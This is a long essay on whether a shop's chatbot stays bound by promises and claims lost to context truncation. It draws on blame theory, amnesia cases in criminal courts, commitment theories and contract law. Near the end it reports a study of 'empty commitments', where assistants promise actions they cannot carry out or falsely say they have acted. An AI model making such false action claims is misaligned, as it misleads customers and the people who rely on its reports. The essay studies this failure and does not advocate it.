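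Suppose the furniture shop tests a summarizer on 200 old conversations that contain a promise, and the summary omits the promise in 40 of them. The shop installs it anyway because it is cheap. If the software shortens 1,000 such conversations a month, the shop can expect about 200 of the summaries to omit the promise. The shop bears some responsibility for these omissions, even though it does not know which customers they will affect. IAI's *Should people be punished for crimes they can't remember committing?* makes this point with Bruce Banner, the comic-book scientist who becomes the Hulk. If Banner could transform at will and knew that the Hulk tended to behave badly, he would bear some responsibility for what the Hulk did, even without controlling the details.

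Smith's scheme involves one agent who performs both acts, so it does not fit the shop exactly. Here the company chooses the summarizer, and the assistant later refuses the waiver. The company is more like a manager who shreds the sales clerks' notes every evening and leaves the clerks to deal with returning customers the next day. The manager is to blame for the broken promises that predictably follow, whether or not the clerks are also to blame.

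Tracing blame to the choice of summarizer accounts only for harm caused by the forgetting. It can explain why the shop is to blame if the assistant refuses the waiver at turn 51 or never corrects the 60-day figure. But the figure was already false at turn 2, before the software had shortened anything. Blame for the original error would have to come from some other choice, such as using a model the shop knew misstated the shop's terms.

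The shop must also know, or have good reason to suspect, that its summarizer tends to drop things customers rely on. Knowing that it loses information is not enough, since every summary leaves something out. Basu (2022) argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* that people can have a duty to forget certain things about others. A shop may have good reason to discard what a customer said about her health while choosing an armchair, but that is no reason to discard the waiver too. How serious the shop's fault is depends on the alternatives it passed up, and here they were easy. It could have told the summarizer to list every promise, or warned the customer that the assistant could no longer see the start of the chat.

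A shop that never tested the summarizer is a harder case. Smith requires the agent to have actually foreseen the risk, so on her account a company could avoid blame by not looking for risks. One answer is that deciding not to test can itself be a benighting act, if someone at the shop knew what a test might reveal. Under Clarke's standard, a company would also be to blame if it never thought about the risk but easily could have. His account seems better suited to businesses, which can assign someone to check.

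### If a chatbot is no fit target of blame

Many people will think it makes no sense to blame a chatbot at all. Clarke requires a responsible agent to have an ordinary adult's capacities to deliberate, decide and act intentionally, and to be able to recognize and respond to moral reasons. Other philosophers he discusses set a different condition, such as Andreas Carlsson, who holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. That would rule out anything that cannot feel. A model's ability to write a good apology does not show that it meets either condition.

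If the assistant meets neither, the dispute about memory doesn't affect whether it is to blame. Khoury and Matheson discuss Brian, who does something wrong and later suffers brain damage so severe that he is no longer a moral agent. They think he has stopped being blameworthy, and Clarke disagrees because Brian was a moral agent when he acted. An assistant that was never a moral agent would be blameless on both views, at turn 5 as well as at turn 51, so there would be no blame for truncation to remove.

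The case against the shop would not change, since it depends on what people there knew and chose. It might even be simpler, because none of them could pass the blame to the assistant. The replay test would still be worth running, because a model that promises free delivery in 60 of 300 replays will keep doing so until someone changes it or its instructions. That is a reason to fix it whether or not anyone calls the tendency a character flaw.

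Some duties to compensate would survive as well. Khoury and Matheson think Leon at 530 is no longer to blame for the massacre, but they accept that he may owe the victims something if he benefited from it. The shop benefited if the 60-day claim persuaded the customer to buy the sofa. Suppose the shop had tested its summarizer carefully, instructed it to retain every promise and warned customers about the cut, but the software still lost turn 4 through an unforeseeable fault. Then perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the customer would still have a reasonable complaint about the $40.

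## How do courts treat a defendant who cannot remember the act?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deserve blame for an act he has forgotten, but criminal courts must still decide such cases. Judges ask separately whether the defendant was responsible when he acted, whether he can have a fair trial now, and whether the state may punish him now. Lost memory hardly matters to responsibility. It can matter to the fairness of a trial, though it almost never stops one. It matters to punishment only when the prisoner can no longer understand why the state is punishing him.

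### No memory and no control

In the early hours of May 24, 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometers to his in-laws' home, where they were asleep. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. His defense was that he had been sleepwalking the whole time.

Five medical experts supported Parks's defence that he was sleepwalking, and the prosecution called none of its own. They testified that a sleepwalker cannot form a plan, intend what he does or stop himself. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992). An act must be voluntary to be a crime. Once Parks had produced evidence that he was sleepwalking, the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily.

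Parks was acquitted because he had no control over what he did. His acquittal did not depend on amnesia, and he was able to tell the police about the attack immediately afterwards. Courts do not excuse someone who knew what he was doing and later forgot it. In *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had strangled an eighteen-year-old woman and said that a "blackness" had come over him. Lord Denning, one of the judges, wrote that "loss of memory afterwards is never a defence in itself". The defence depends on whether the man was conscious at the time. Denning added that a defendant's own word about this would rarely be enough without medical evidence.

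A very drunk person may lose control and also forget, and in English law the crime determines whether drunkenness is a defense. Denning explained that a man too drunk to know what he is doing has a defense to murder, which requires a specific intent, but that a court can still convict him of manslaughter, which does not. The House of Lords confirmed this approach in *DPP v Majewski* (1976). Majewski had taken drugs and alcohol, attacked people in a pub and then the police, and said he remembered none of it. His intoxication was no defense because he had chosen to get intoxicated and assault requires no specific intent. Molyneux had given Locke much the same reason for punishing the drunkard.

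The furniture shop's assistant made its promise while the whole conversation was still in its context window, so under the courts' approach the later truncation cannot excuse it. A technical fault that garbled the reply on its way to the customer would be closer to Parks.

A defendant excused because he had no control might repeat the act. The experts in Parks's case thought this extremely unlikely, which helped him, but two of the judges still wanted the trial judge to consider an order to keep the peace. In a later case, *R. v. Luedecke (J.)*, the Ontario Court of Appeal set aside the acquittal of a man with a sleep disorder. It ordered a new trial solely to decide between an acquittal and a finding that he was not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The court strongly preferred the second verdict, which would let the authorities keep supervising him.

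### A trial the defendant can only watch

A defendant who was fully responsible for a crime may still be unable to defend himself against the charge. In July 1959, someone shot and killed a London detective, and police arrested Guenter Podola three days later. He said he had lost all memory of events up to the day after his arrest. The prosecution said that Podola, who faced a death sentence, was faking from "the strongest motive in the world", according to *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

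*R. v. Podola*, a case note by Brown (1960), describes a murder trial in which the defendant claimed amnesia. Podola's lawyer blamed the amnesia on fear caused by the violence of the arrest, and compared his client's mind to a railway engine that had shed a carriage but kept running. The trial court spent nine days on preliminary issues, and the jury decided that the amnesia was not genuine. A second jury convicted Podola of murder.

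The Court of Criminal Appeal held that even a genuine loss of memory would not have prevented the trial. Under a test from 1836, a defendant must have enough intellect to "comprehend" the proceedings and make a proper defense. The court took "comprehend" to mean only "understand". Podola could follow what people said in court, so he was fit for trial, and the state hanged him.

Brown objects that a defendant who cannot remember the act can follow his trial only as a spectator would, knowing just what he sees and hears in the courtroom. For example, prosecutors might accuse a motorist of reckless driving when a passenger had forced him to drive that way and then run off. If a concussion erased the motorist's memory of this, he would have a good defense but no way of knowing it.

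The judges worried mainly that if Podola won, anyone who had been drunk or concussed might claim to be unfit for trial. Brown replies that few people would try this unless they faced execution, because the authorities could detain an unfit defendant indefinitely. The fear of faking had some basis, though. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, told the Nuremberg court on November 30, 1945, that he had been pretending to have lost his memory. The same day, according to the hearing transcript, *30 Nov. 45*, the British prosecutor David Maxwell-Fyfe told the judges that, to his knowledge, English law had never let such a loss of memory bar a trial or a punishment.

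### Wilson's missing three weeks

The US standard for fitness to stand trial comes from *Dusky v. United States*, a 1960 Supreme Court decision. The defendant must be able to consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding and understand the proceedings rationally and factually. Dusky said he remembered nothing of the kidnapping. But as Tysse (2005) notes in *The Right to an "Imperfect" Trial*, he did not argue that this should stop his trial, so the decision left the role of memory unclear.

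In Robert Wilson's case, the government accepted that his amnesia was real. On October 2, 1964, two men robbed a driver of his car at gunpoint in Washington, and about twenty minutes later two men held up a pharmacy. The police chased the stolen car until it crashed. One of the two men in it died. The other, Wilson, fractured his skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost all memory of the time from the afternoon of the robberies until he woke up, but his mind was otherwise sound.

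In *United States v. Wilson* (1966), Judge McGuire of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that amnesia should prevent a trial only if the missing memory is crucial to the defense. It is not crucial if the defense can get "substantially the same information" elsewhere. A judge had at first found the defendant, Wilson, unfit for trial and sent him to a hospital, where he stayed for 14 months. The hospital then reported that he had no mental disorder and that it had no grounds to keep him, and McGuire decided that the trial could go ahead.

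McGuire relied on a Kansas case, *State v. Severns* (1959), in which a man lost his memory between his first trial and his retrial. The transcript of the first trial included his own testimony, so he and his lawyers could read what he no longer remembered. The Kansas court allowed the retrial, reasoning that he was entitled to a fair trial but not a perfect one.

Another judge then convicted Wilson of assault and robbery, and he appealed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Wilson v. United States* (1968), the appeals court accepted McGuire's general approach but sent the case back. A ruling before trial, it reasoned, is only a prediction that the trial will be fair. The trial judge therefore had to make detailed written findings on whether the amnesia had in fact made it unfair, considering:

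1. how far the amnesia affected Wilson's ability to consult and help his lawyer;
2. how far it affected his ability to testify for himself;
3. how far the defense could reconstruct the evidence from other sources, including evidence of an alibi;
4. how far the government helped with that reconstruction;
5. how strong the prosecution's case was, and especially whether it ruled out every reasonable hypothesis of innocence;
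6. any other facts bearing on whether the trial was fair.

If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defense without his amnesia, the judge had to presume that he would have. If the trial had been unfair, the judge had to set aside the conviction. The government could then retry Wilson, but if it could not overcome the unfairness, the court would dismiss the charges.

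Nothing could restore Wilson's ability to testify about the robberies, so in practice the fairness of his trial depended mostly on other sources of information and on the government's help. McGuire had pointed out that the prosecution holds much of what a defense needs, such as the names of witnesses. A prosecutor who withheld this information could therefore make an amnesic defendant's trial unfair when it could otherwise have been fair.

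Judge Leventhal agreed with this general approach and called the standards "sound and workable". He was satisfied that Wilson's trial had been fair and would have upheld the conviction, but he voted to send the case back, partly to avoid a three-way split. He saw no significant difference between Wilson and a man who had been too drunk to remember, and thought either could rightly be held responsible for what he did if the evidence was clear.

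Judge Fahy, dissenting, thought that trying Wilson was much like trying him in his absence. An ordinary defendant who has forgotten a particular day can still say that he has never sold drugs or never been to a certain house. Wilson could not rule out having gone anywhere or done anything during the period he had forgotten. Fahy argued that a further hearing would not help, because Wilson would be no more able to assist his lawyer there than he had been at the trial.

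Fahy describes well what Wilson had lost, but his conclusion is harder to accept. Under it, Wilson would have gone free despite strong evidence of armed robbery, because he crashed while escaping. No hospital could lawfully have held him, since McGuire had found that he was neither insane nor dangerous.

### What later courts kept

The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Swanson* (1978) concerned a plot to extort money from 28 residents of a town in Georgia. Jack Phipps, one of the two defendants, said he could not remember mailing the letters or telephoning his accomplice, although he remembered the rest of those weeks. The court held that judges should decide such cases according to the circumstances of each. They might ask whether anyone could reconstruct the crime and the defendant's whereabouts without his testimony, and whether the government's files would fill gaps in his memory.

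Phipps lost. His fingerprints or palm prints were on the letters or envelopes, and in a spelling test he misspelled the same words that were misspelled in the letters. He had told his psychiatrist, under the sedative sodium amytal, that he had discussed the scheme as a joke. The court gave this little weight, partly because the tape of the interview suggested that the psychiatrist might have given him the idea.

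Judge Gee agreed with the result but thought that amnesia should have no bearing on fitness for trial. He compared losing a memory to losing an alibi witness who dies before the trial. In his view, it might still be a reason to make the prosecution disclose more, or to delay the trial if the memory is coming back. The comparison works fairly well for Phipps, who remembered most of the period, but less well for Wilson, because a man whose alibi witness has died at least knows that he had an alibi and can look for someone else who saw him.

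In *People v. Palmer* (2001), Dennis Palmer was charged with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. Seventeen days later, a vehicle transmission fell on his head, and he forgot the circumstances of his arrest. The Colorado Supreme Court held that amnesia makes a defendant unfit to stand trial only if it leaves him unable to understand the proceedings or assist in his defense. Judges should consider all the circumstances, but they do not have to use the *Wilson* list or make findings after the trial.

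The court noted that before the accident, Palmer had a chance to tell his lawyer what happened. Justice Bender, who dissented in part, replied that nobody had established whether he did. Bender wanted the trial judge to use the *Wilson* factors as guidance. He also noted that Palmer could repeat three words immediately but recall none of them five minutes later. When the psychiatrist asked Palmer how he could help his attorney, he answered, "telling him what happened".

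The disagreement between Bender and the majority would arise in a chat that the software had compacted. It is easy to show that the software had a chance to write the promise into the summary before it discarded turn 4, but someone has to read the summary to find out whether it did.

The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, also refused to require a review after the trial. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* (2007), a summary in a psychiatry journal, describes its decision in *United States v. Andrews* (2006). Rodney Andrews used so much heroin and alcohol that he claimed not to know where he was for much of the first half of 2001, when someone robbed a bank in Wisconsin. Three years later, DNA from cigarette butts at the scene matched his. The court listed factors much like those in *Wilson*, including whether the defense could reconstruct events without the defendant and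 whether government files would help. It upheld the conviction because it saw no sign that Andrews and his lawyer had been unable to reconstruct the events.

Accounts of *Wilson*'s influence differ. The Colorado Supreme Court wrote that many courts had adopted both its factors and its procedure, while Tysse cites a 2003 article by Robert Miller that found only a few courts had explicitly discussed the factors. According to the 2007 summary, no other federal appeals court requires the review after trial. Probably the procedure largely failed to spread, but courts in later cases still asked the questions about reconstruction and the government's files under other names.

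### How often defendants claim amnesia

Tysse collects figures from several decades of research. In a 1979 study of 30 patients on a forensic psychiatry ward who had killed someone, 60% claimed some amnesia. A 1985 article reported published estimates of 10% to 70% for accused murderers. A 2002 review by Maaike Cima and colleagues gave a range of 20% to 30% for violent offenders and estimated that at least a fifth of amnesia claims were false. In a 2004 study by Cima's group, reported in the 2007 summary, 23% of male forensic inpatients facing serious charges claimed partial or total amnesia. These samples lean toward people whom the courts had already sent to psychiatrists, so they are weak evidence about defendants in general.

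A claim of amnesia almost never prevents a trial. Tysse, relying on the 1985 article, reports that no American court had ever found a defendant incompetent solely because of amnesia. Wilson's case is an exception, since a judge found him unfit in 1965 based on a hospital report about his amnesia and reconsidered only after the hospital changed its opinion. But the 2007 summary also reports that no court had treated amnesia as an automatic bar to trial.

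### Punishing someone who has forgotten

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985, and the state sentenced him to death. Decades later he had a series of strokes and developed vascular dementia, and he said he could no longer remember the killing. The US Constitution forbids executing a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding why the state wants to execute him. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that a prisoner can have this understanding without remembering the crime.

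Justice Kagan's opinion uses an everyday example. You probably don't recall your first day of school, but if your mother told you that the school had sent you home for hitting a classmate, you would easily understand the story. Similarly, a prisoner who learns from others what he did can understand why the state wants to punish him for it. The Court requires only that he grasp the connection between the crime and the penalty, which another person can explain to him. Dufner, by contrast, thinks that an offender must be able to appreciate from the inside that he committed the crime.

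This assumes that he can remember the explanation. The Supreme Court accepted that memory loss could help show a lack of understanding, for example if a prisoner quickly forgets whatever anyone tells him about his crime and punishment. It also held that dementia can make a prisoner unfit for execution even if he has no delusions. The Alabama court might have thought otherwise, so the justices sent the case back.

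Utah's courts dealt with a similar case in 2025. Ralph Menzies, sentenced to death for a 1986 murder, had also developed vascular dementia. A judge found in June that he still understood why the state wanted to execute him. In August, a week before the scheduled execution, the Utah Supreme Court called it off so that a lower court could reconsider his condition. He died in November before the courts had resolved the matter.

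Juries can be hard to persuade that a defendant who cannot retain new information is unfit for trial. *R v M* (2003), a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London defense lawyers, describes a man whose lawyers said his short-term memory was too poor for him to follow the proceedings. He thought he was fit, and the jury agreed. The appeal court did not find the jury's decision perverse.

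A shortened chat has the same difficulty retaining explanations. If the customer pasted the promise into the conversation at turn 51, the model could read it and discuss it sensibly while it stayed in the window. The software would drop it again at turn 91, and she would have to paste it back in.

### The furniture shop and the *Wilson* factors

Judges in these cases repeatedly ask whether a record or another person can supply what the defendant has forgotten. Severns had his transcript, Wilson had the prosecution's evidence, and Madison had people who could tell him what he had done. This approach suits a chat unusually well, because the model only ever had turn 4 as text, and a transcript can restore all of it.

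Suppose the customer claims her free delivery at turn 51, and someone at the shop has to decide whether the assistant can fairly answer for what it said at turn 4. The assistant is in Wilson's position and the customer is in the prosecutor's, but the shop holds the files. The table omits the sixth factor because it is open-ended.

| *Wilson* factor | With the full transcript | Without it |
|---|---|---|
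| Consulting and assisting | The model can read turns 1 to 10 and discuss them. | It can discuss only turns 11 to 50 and whatever the customer tells it. |
| Testifying | It can quote turn 4, as any other reader could. | It can say only that it has no record of the promise. |
| Reconstructing events | Anyone can check the exact words and any conditions. | The price list gives the right total, but no list or policy mentions the promise. |
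| Help from whoever holds the files | The shop supplies the log to the model and the customer. | The shop has deleted the log or keeps it back. |
| Strength of the case | The log settles what the assistant wrote. | The case rests on the customer's screenshot or her word. |

If the assistant has the transcript, its loss of memory creates almost no unfairness. The full record also protects the shop against a claim that is accurate but incomplete. If turn 5 had limited the waiver to orders placed that day, a screenshot of turn 4 alone would omit that limit, and the assistant, like Brown's concussed motorist, would have a good defense it did not know about.

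Without the transcript, the shop's other records cannot show what the assistant told the customer, and asking the model what it would probably have said helps little. The court in *Swanson* distrusted a memory that the psychiatrist might have suggested, and a model asked whether it promised free delivery may likewise give the answer the question suggests.

Applying the *Wilson* presumption here would make matters worse for the customer, because any substantial possibility that the missing turns contained a defense would count in favor of the assistant, and so in practice of the shop. But the shop has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than Wilson, who did not choose to lose his memory. Fahy, quoting a law journal, wrote that amnesia is voluntary only if a person intended to destroy the memory or knew that his conduct would probably do so. A shop that sets its software to delete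 the oldest turns knows that they will be lost. Its claim is weaker still if it also failed to keep a log.

The analogy fails because the assistant does not stand to lose what a defendant does. Courts worry about trying an amnesic defendant because they may imprison or execute an innocent person. The assistant faces neither, and no one has shown that it has any interests that an unfair finding would harm. The shop does have something at stake, but it has not lost its memory as Wilson did, since its staff can read the logs and decide what to keep. Halting Wilson's trial would have spared him a prison sentence, but dropping the complaint because the assistant could no longer see turn 4 would spare the assistant nothing and leave the customer to pay the $40.

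## Does a promise or a claim still bind a speaker who has forgotten it?

Unlike a criminal trial, which concerns a past act, a promise concerns something the speaker has yet to do, so someone who forgets it can still keep it if another person reminds him in time. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport on Friday and then forget, she can phone on Thursday night, and you will owe her the lift as much as you did before. Several theories of conversation explain this by treating commitments as public, meaning that they depend on what the speaker said, whatever he now believes or remembers.

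### Hamblin's commitment store

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin modeled how two people argue. Each has a commitment store, a running list of the statements he has made or accepted. A speaker who has to stay consistent may add a new statement only if it fits with the ones already in his store. He removes a statement by retracting it.

The store can contain commitments that the speaker does not believe. *Commitment*, De Brabanter and Dendale's survey of how linguists and philosophers use the term, quotes Hamblin's remark that "our saying it commits us whether we believe it or not". *Editors' Introduction* (Walton and Johnson, 2011), which opens a journal issue on Hamblin, contrasts his model with the more usual picture of a rational agent, which starts from private beliefs, desires and intentions. Hamblin's reasoning extends easily to memory, which is just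 as private as belief.

The table shows the assistant's commitments in the furniture shop chat as they appear on the customer's screen and in the text the model receives.

| Stage | Customer's record | Model's text |
|---|---|---|
| After turn 2 | Returns are free for 60 days | The same |
| After turn 4 | Also: the $40 delivery fee will be waived | The same |
| After turn 6 | Also: the total is $1,240 | The same |
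| Turn 51, opening turns cut | All three | None of them |
| Turn 51, opening turns summarized | All three | "Discussed returns, delivery and price" |

The store was already inconsistent at turn 6. De Brabanter and Dendale explain that someone who asserts that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal is also committed to Socrates being mortal, even without saying so. Similarly, an assistant that gives prices of $900, $340 and $180 is committed to a total of $1,420, whatever total it then states. In Hamblin's model, as *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) describes it, one participant can demand that the other resolve a contradiction, and the other must then give up one of the two statements.

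When the software cut the opening turns, the assistant didn't withdraw any commitment and the customer didn't release it from any. By Hamblin's rules, the assistant's commitment store at turn 51 therefore still matches the customer's record, even though the model's text is now an incomplete copy of that store.

Designers of software agents that argue with each other have often stored an agent's beliefs separately from its commitments. Parsons and Sklar's *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue* describes agents with one set for beliefs and a separate commitment store for what they have said. An ordinary chat assistant has only its context window for both, so when the software shortens the context to save space, it may also delete the model's only record of its commitments.

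In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) allows for commitments that even their holder does not know about. He divides the commitment store into a light side of explicit commitments and a dark side of commitments that people have to infer, for example from someone's general political position. In some of his formal dialogues, if a player wrongly denies a dark-side commitment, it moves to the light side, and the player may be unable to retract it immediately. The dark side is usually hidden from the other participant. Truncation reverses this, because the customer can still read the promise that the assistant made at turn 4 but can no longer see.

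### Whose scoreboard counts?

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. At any stage a baseball game has a score, which for Lewis includes strikes and outs as well as runs, and the score determines what the players may do next. A conversation also has a score, which includes what the speakers take for granted and which cat they mean by "the cat".

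Lewis says a score can be defined by applying the rules to the history of play, or as whatever the scoreboard shows. The scoreboard might be the stadium lights, the umpire's mind, or everyone's minds so far as they agree. For conversation he tentatively prefers a middle way, in which the score is whatever the speakers' mental scoreboards register, and something counts as a mental scoreboard if it tracks the conversation roughly as the rules require.

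These definitions give different results at turn 51. If the history determines the score, the promise is still part of it because nothing after turn 4 removed it, but if the score is whatever both scoreboards agree on, the promise is gone. Lewis notes that the score cannot be wrong under the scoreboard definition, but it can stand in an "abnormal and undesired relation to its causes", and someone may be to blame for that.

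Lewis's scoreboard definition works quite well for interpreting what people say. When the customer writes "the terms we agreed", she has particular terms in mind, but the model can't find any that the phrase refers to. Lewis did not offer the definition as an account of promising, and it would be a strange one, because anyone could cancel a promise by wiping his own scoreboard.

He also points out that conversations, unlike baseball, adapt to what people say. A batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. In a conversation, when someone takes a new assumption for granted, it usually takes effect unless somebody objects. Suppose the assistant writes at turn 51, "With the delivery fee, your order comes to $1,460", and the customer does not comment. Both sides now proceed as if she will pay the fee. Her silence should not count as a release, since she may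 have missed the extra $40 or assumed that the shop would take it off later.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom has each participant keep their own score of what everyone, including themselves, is committed to and entitled to say, instead of sharing a common scoreboard. These scores can differ, and a person can have a commitment that they do not acknowledge. On this account, the customer still attributes the promise to the assistant, the assistant does not acknowledge it, and they settle the disagreement by producing evidence. Brandom also holds that an assertion entitles others to repeat it and to refer any challenge back to the original speaker. If the customer tells her husband that returns are free for 60 days and he doubts it, she should be able to send him to the assistant, but at turn 51 the assistant would not know why she had sent him.

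*Scorekeeping* (2018), a paper on Lewis's idea, argues that an assertion both proposes to add information to what the speakers share and commits the speaker. Truncation can remove the shared information without removing the commitment. The 60-day figure is no longer shared information at turn 51, but whoever stated it still has a duty to stand by it or take it back.

### Consistency after the cut

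Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) apply these theories to language models in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*. They expect several problems when a conversation outgrows the context window, including a loss of "diachronic consistency", a speaker's ability to remain consistent, and to seem so, over a long exchange. People who change their minds usually say so, which lets their listeners adjust. A model that has lost its earlier statements may contradict them without any signal. In one of their examples, an assistant recommends a fix for a technical problem and later suggests a conflicting one because the first recommendation is no longer in its context window.

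They describe the result as misalignment with "prior commitments", which makes sense only if the commitments still hold after the text is gone. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often such contradictions occur.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick doubt that any single remedy is enough. Summaries suffer from what they call compression bias, because the model may not keep what the user considers most important. A larger context window does not identify which parts of the conversation matter. A model that keeps too much may also mix up separate topics, for example by answering a billing question with steps for fixing a software bug. They conclude that designers face a dilemma between making a model remember too little and making it remember too much.

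The dilemma seems less serious for commitments than for conversation in general. The three statements in the furniture chat would fit in a list of about thirty words, which is unlikely to confuse the model. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also want users to be able to ask a model how it understands the current context. If the customer asked at turn 50, "What have you promised me so far?", she would at least discover what was missing before she ordered.

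### The delivery fee

A promise binds until the speaker keeps it or the person he made it to releases him. In Krabbe's example, someone assures his partner he will be home at six because guests are coming, then calls to say he will not be back before ten. Calling is better than not turning up, but it does not release him from the promise, and without a serious reason he can expect hard questions.

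Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Some appeal to a useful social practice, some to the expectations a promise raises, and others to a power people have to obligate themselves by saying so. On all these accounts, a speaker who forgets a promise is still bound by it. Suppose a shop's AI promises a customer free delivery and then forgets. Promising would be a much less useful practice if forgetting cancelled the promise, the customer still expects free delivery, and only she can release the shop. The accounts differ more if she forgets too, because charging her then disappoints no expectation. She could still find the promise in her transcript a month later and reasonably ask for her $40 back.

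Forgetting can excuse lateness. If the shop charges the fee on Monday because the assistant lost the promise, and refunds it on Thursday when the customer sends a screenshot, it has kept its promise three days late. Whether anyone deserves blame for the delay is a separate matter. If the shop sees the screenshot and still refuses the refund, forgetting no longer explains the refusal. Some promises cannot be kept late. If the assistant had promised delivery before a party on Saturday, a reminder on Sunday would be useless, and the shop would owe the customer something else.

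### The return period

A claim creates a different duty from a promise. Krabbe calls a statement an assertion if the speaker has to defend it when someone challenges it. A speaker who cannot defend an assertion should withdraw it. The 60-day figure has no defense, so the assistant should withdraw it.

Withdrawing one statement often means withdrawing others. In Krabbe's example, Peter argues that the skating weather will hold because John says the almanac predicts it. When Peter gives up on the almanac, he can no longer use John's word as a reason, because John was only reporting the almanac's prediction.

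Suppose the customer mentioned at turn 12 that she was moving house in five weeks, and the assistant advised her to order now because she could still return the sofa if it did not fit the new living room. That advice is sound if the return period is 60 days, but bad if it is 30. At turn 51, turn 12 is still in the context window, but turn 2 is not. Stating the correct period would not retract the bad advice, so a proper withdrawal has to cover both the period and the advice.

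Krabbe adds that someone who retracts an assertion during an argument need not justify it, because he is conceding to the other side. This is reasonable when only the argument is at stake, but a customer who has bought a sofa because of a claim wants more than a retraction.

### The wrong total

The $1,240 total is also an assertion, but there is nothing to argue about. The customer needs the shop to correct the figure and then repair any harm it caused. If she has already transferred $1,240, for example, the shop should let her choose between paying the remaining $180 and getting her money back, and should not charge her for the late payment.

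A listener has less reason to hold a speaker to an obvious mistake than to a promise. If the user noticed at turn 6 that the assistant had left out the table, and she didn't mention it, she was not relying on the total.

### The objective theory of contract

Contract law reaches similar results for similar reasons. Under the objective theory, courts ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from a speaker's words and conduct, and what the speaker privately meant usually does not matter. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that a party would be held to the usual meaning of his words even if twenty bishops proved that he had intended something else.

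In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had been drinking wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking. The court ordered him to sell, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Forgetting an agreement afterwards would hardly be a better defense than having secretly joked when making it.

Forgetting an offer does not withdraw it, because forgetting tells the other side nothing. A person can normally withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it, but the withdrawal has to reach them first. In *Byrne v. Van Tienhoven* (1880), a seller in Cardiff posted a letter withdrawing his offer to buyers in New York. They accepted by telegram before the letter arrived, and the English court held that there was a contract.

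So if the promise at turn 4 was part of an offer, and the customer orders at turn 51 on the agreed terms, the chatbot's loss of the earlier turns does not help the shop. A contract still has other requirements. For instance, a bare promise of a gift is generally unenforceable, so it helps the customer that the waiver was part of a sale. Whether a company is bound by its chatbot's words at all is another legal question.

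The theory also protects a speaker whose listener knows of the mistake. In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per skin, which made the goods far too cheap. The court refused to hold the sellers to it because the buyer must have realized the mistake. A customer who knew that $1,240 left out the table would also have difficulty enforcing that figure.

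### Can a chatbot promise or assert anything?

All of this assumes that someone made a promise at turn 4. The American philosopher John Searle set out conditions for promising in *Speech Acts* (1969). Roughly, a speaker makes a sincere promise if:

1. he says that he will do something in the future;
2. the listener would like him to do it, and he believes this;
3. it is not obvious that he would do it anyway;
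4. he intends to do it;
5. he intends his words to put him under an obligation to do it.

The customer wants the waiver and would not otherwise get it, so much of what Searle requires is in place. The conditions about beliefs and intentions are harder to meet. Searle allowed that a liar who never means to keep his word has still promised, so promising does not require the fourth condition, but he kept the fifth. Someone who doubts that a language model intends anything will conclude that turn 4 only looked like a promise. The same doubt applies to claims, because Searle later defined the point of an assertion as committing the speaker to something being true.

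Sterken and Kirkpatrick say that language models lack "genuine intentionality", but they also want a model to keep track of the speech acts it performs, and these views are hard to reconcile. Hamblin's approach avoids the problem because a commitment store requires no state of mind. But a list of commitments does not make the model able to honor them when, for example, doing so means giving up $40 that it does not have.

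One answer is that the assistant speaks for the shop. When a sales clerk tells a customer, "We'll waive the fee," the shop has promised, and it remains bound if the clerk forgets, resigns or dies. On this view the shop is still bound after the cut at turn 44, because its promise never depended on what the assistant's context window held. An objection is that the clerk had intentions and some authority, whereas nobody at the shop thought about this waiver. But the shop did decide to let the assistant discuss terms with customers, much as it might let a machine take their money.

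A more skeptical view is that nobody promised or asserted anything. The shop used software to produce text that it knew people would rely on, as a railway does when it prints a timetable. If the text is wrong, the shop should correct it and perhaps compensate people who relied on it. Forgetting is irrelevant on this view too, since a railway is responsible for its timetable even though a timetable has no memory.

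How much the shop owes the customer can depend on which of these views is right. If the shop promised, it owes her the full $40. If it only published unreliable text, it owes her whatever she lost by relying on it. Suppose a rival sells the same furniture at the same prices and charges $15 for delivery. She would have bought there, so her loss is $25. If every other shop charges at least $40 for delivery, she has lost nothing. The company view seems closer to how customers understand an offer to waive a fee, but the text view fits the case of the wrong total better, since nobody meant to offer a free table.

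### Promises that were empty from the start

Searle also assumed that a person who promises something is able to do it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often chatbots fail this condition. They define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the assistant's tools or runtime can carry out the action. The runtime is the software that determines when the model runs. For example, an assistant that runs only when the user writes cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow".

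A promise can be empty because the assistant lacks the means to keep it, as when it offers to send an email without an email tool. The assistant may also not be running at the right time, or keeping the promise may depend on a colleague it cannot contact. Tang and colleagues also counted two related failures. In a false action claim, the assistant says, for example, that it has set a reminder when it has not. In an unanchored promise, the assistant could do what it promised but never makes the necessary tool call.

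They wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across conversations. They then gave these to models in five setups:

- no tools;
- basic tools such as a clock and a calculator;
- basic tools plus a scheduler;
- basic tools plus a memory that lasts between conversations;
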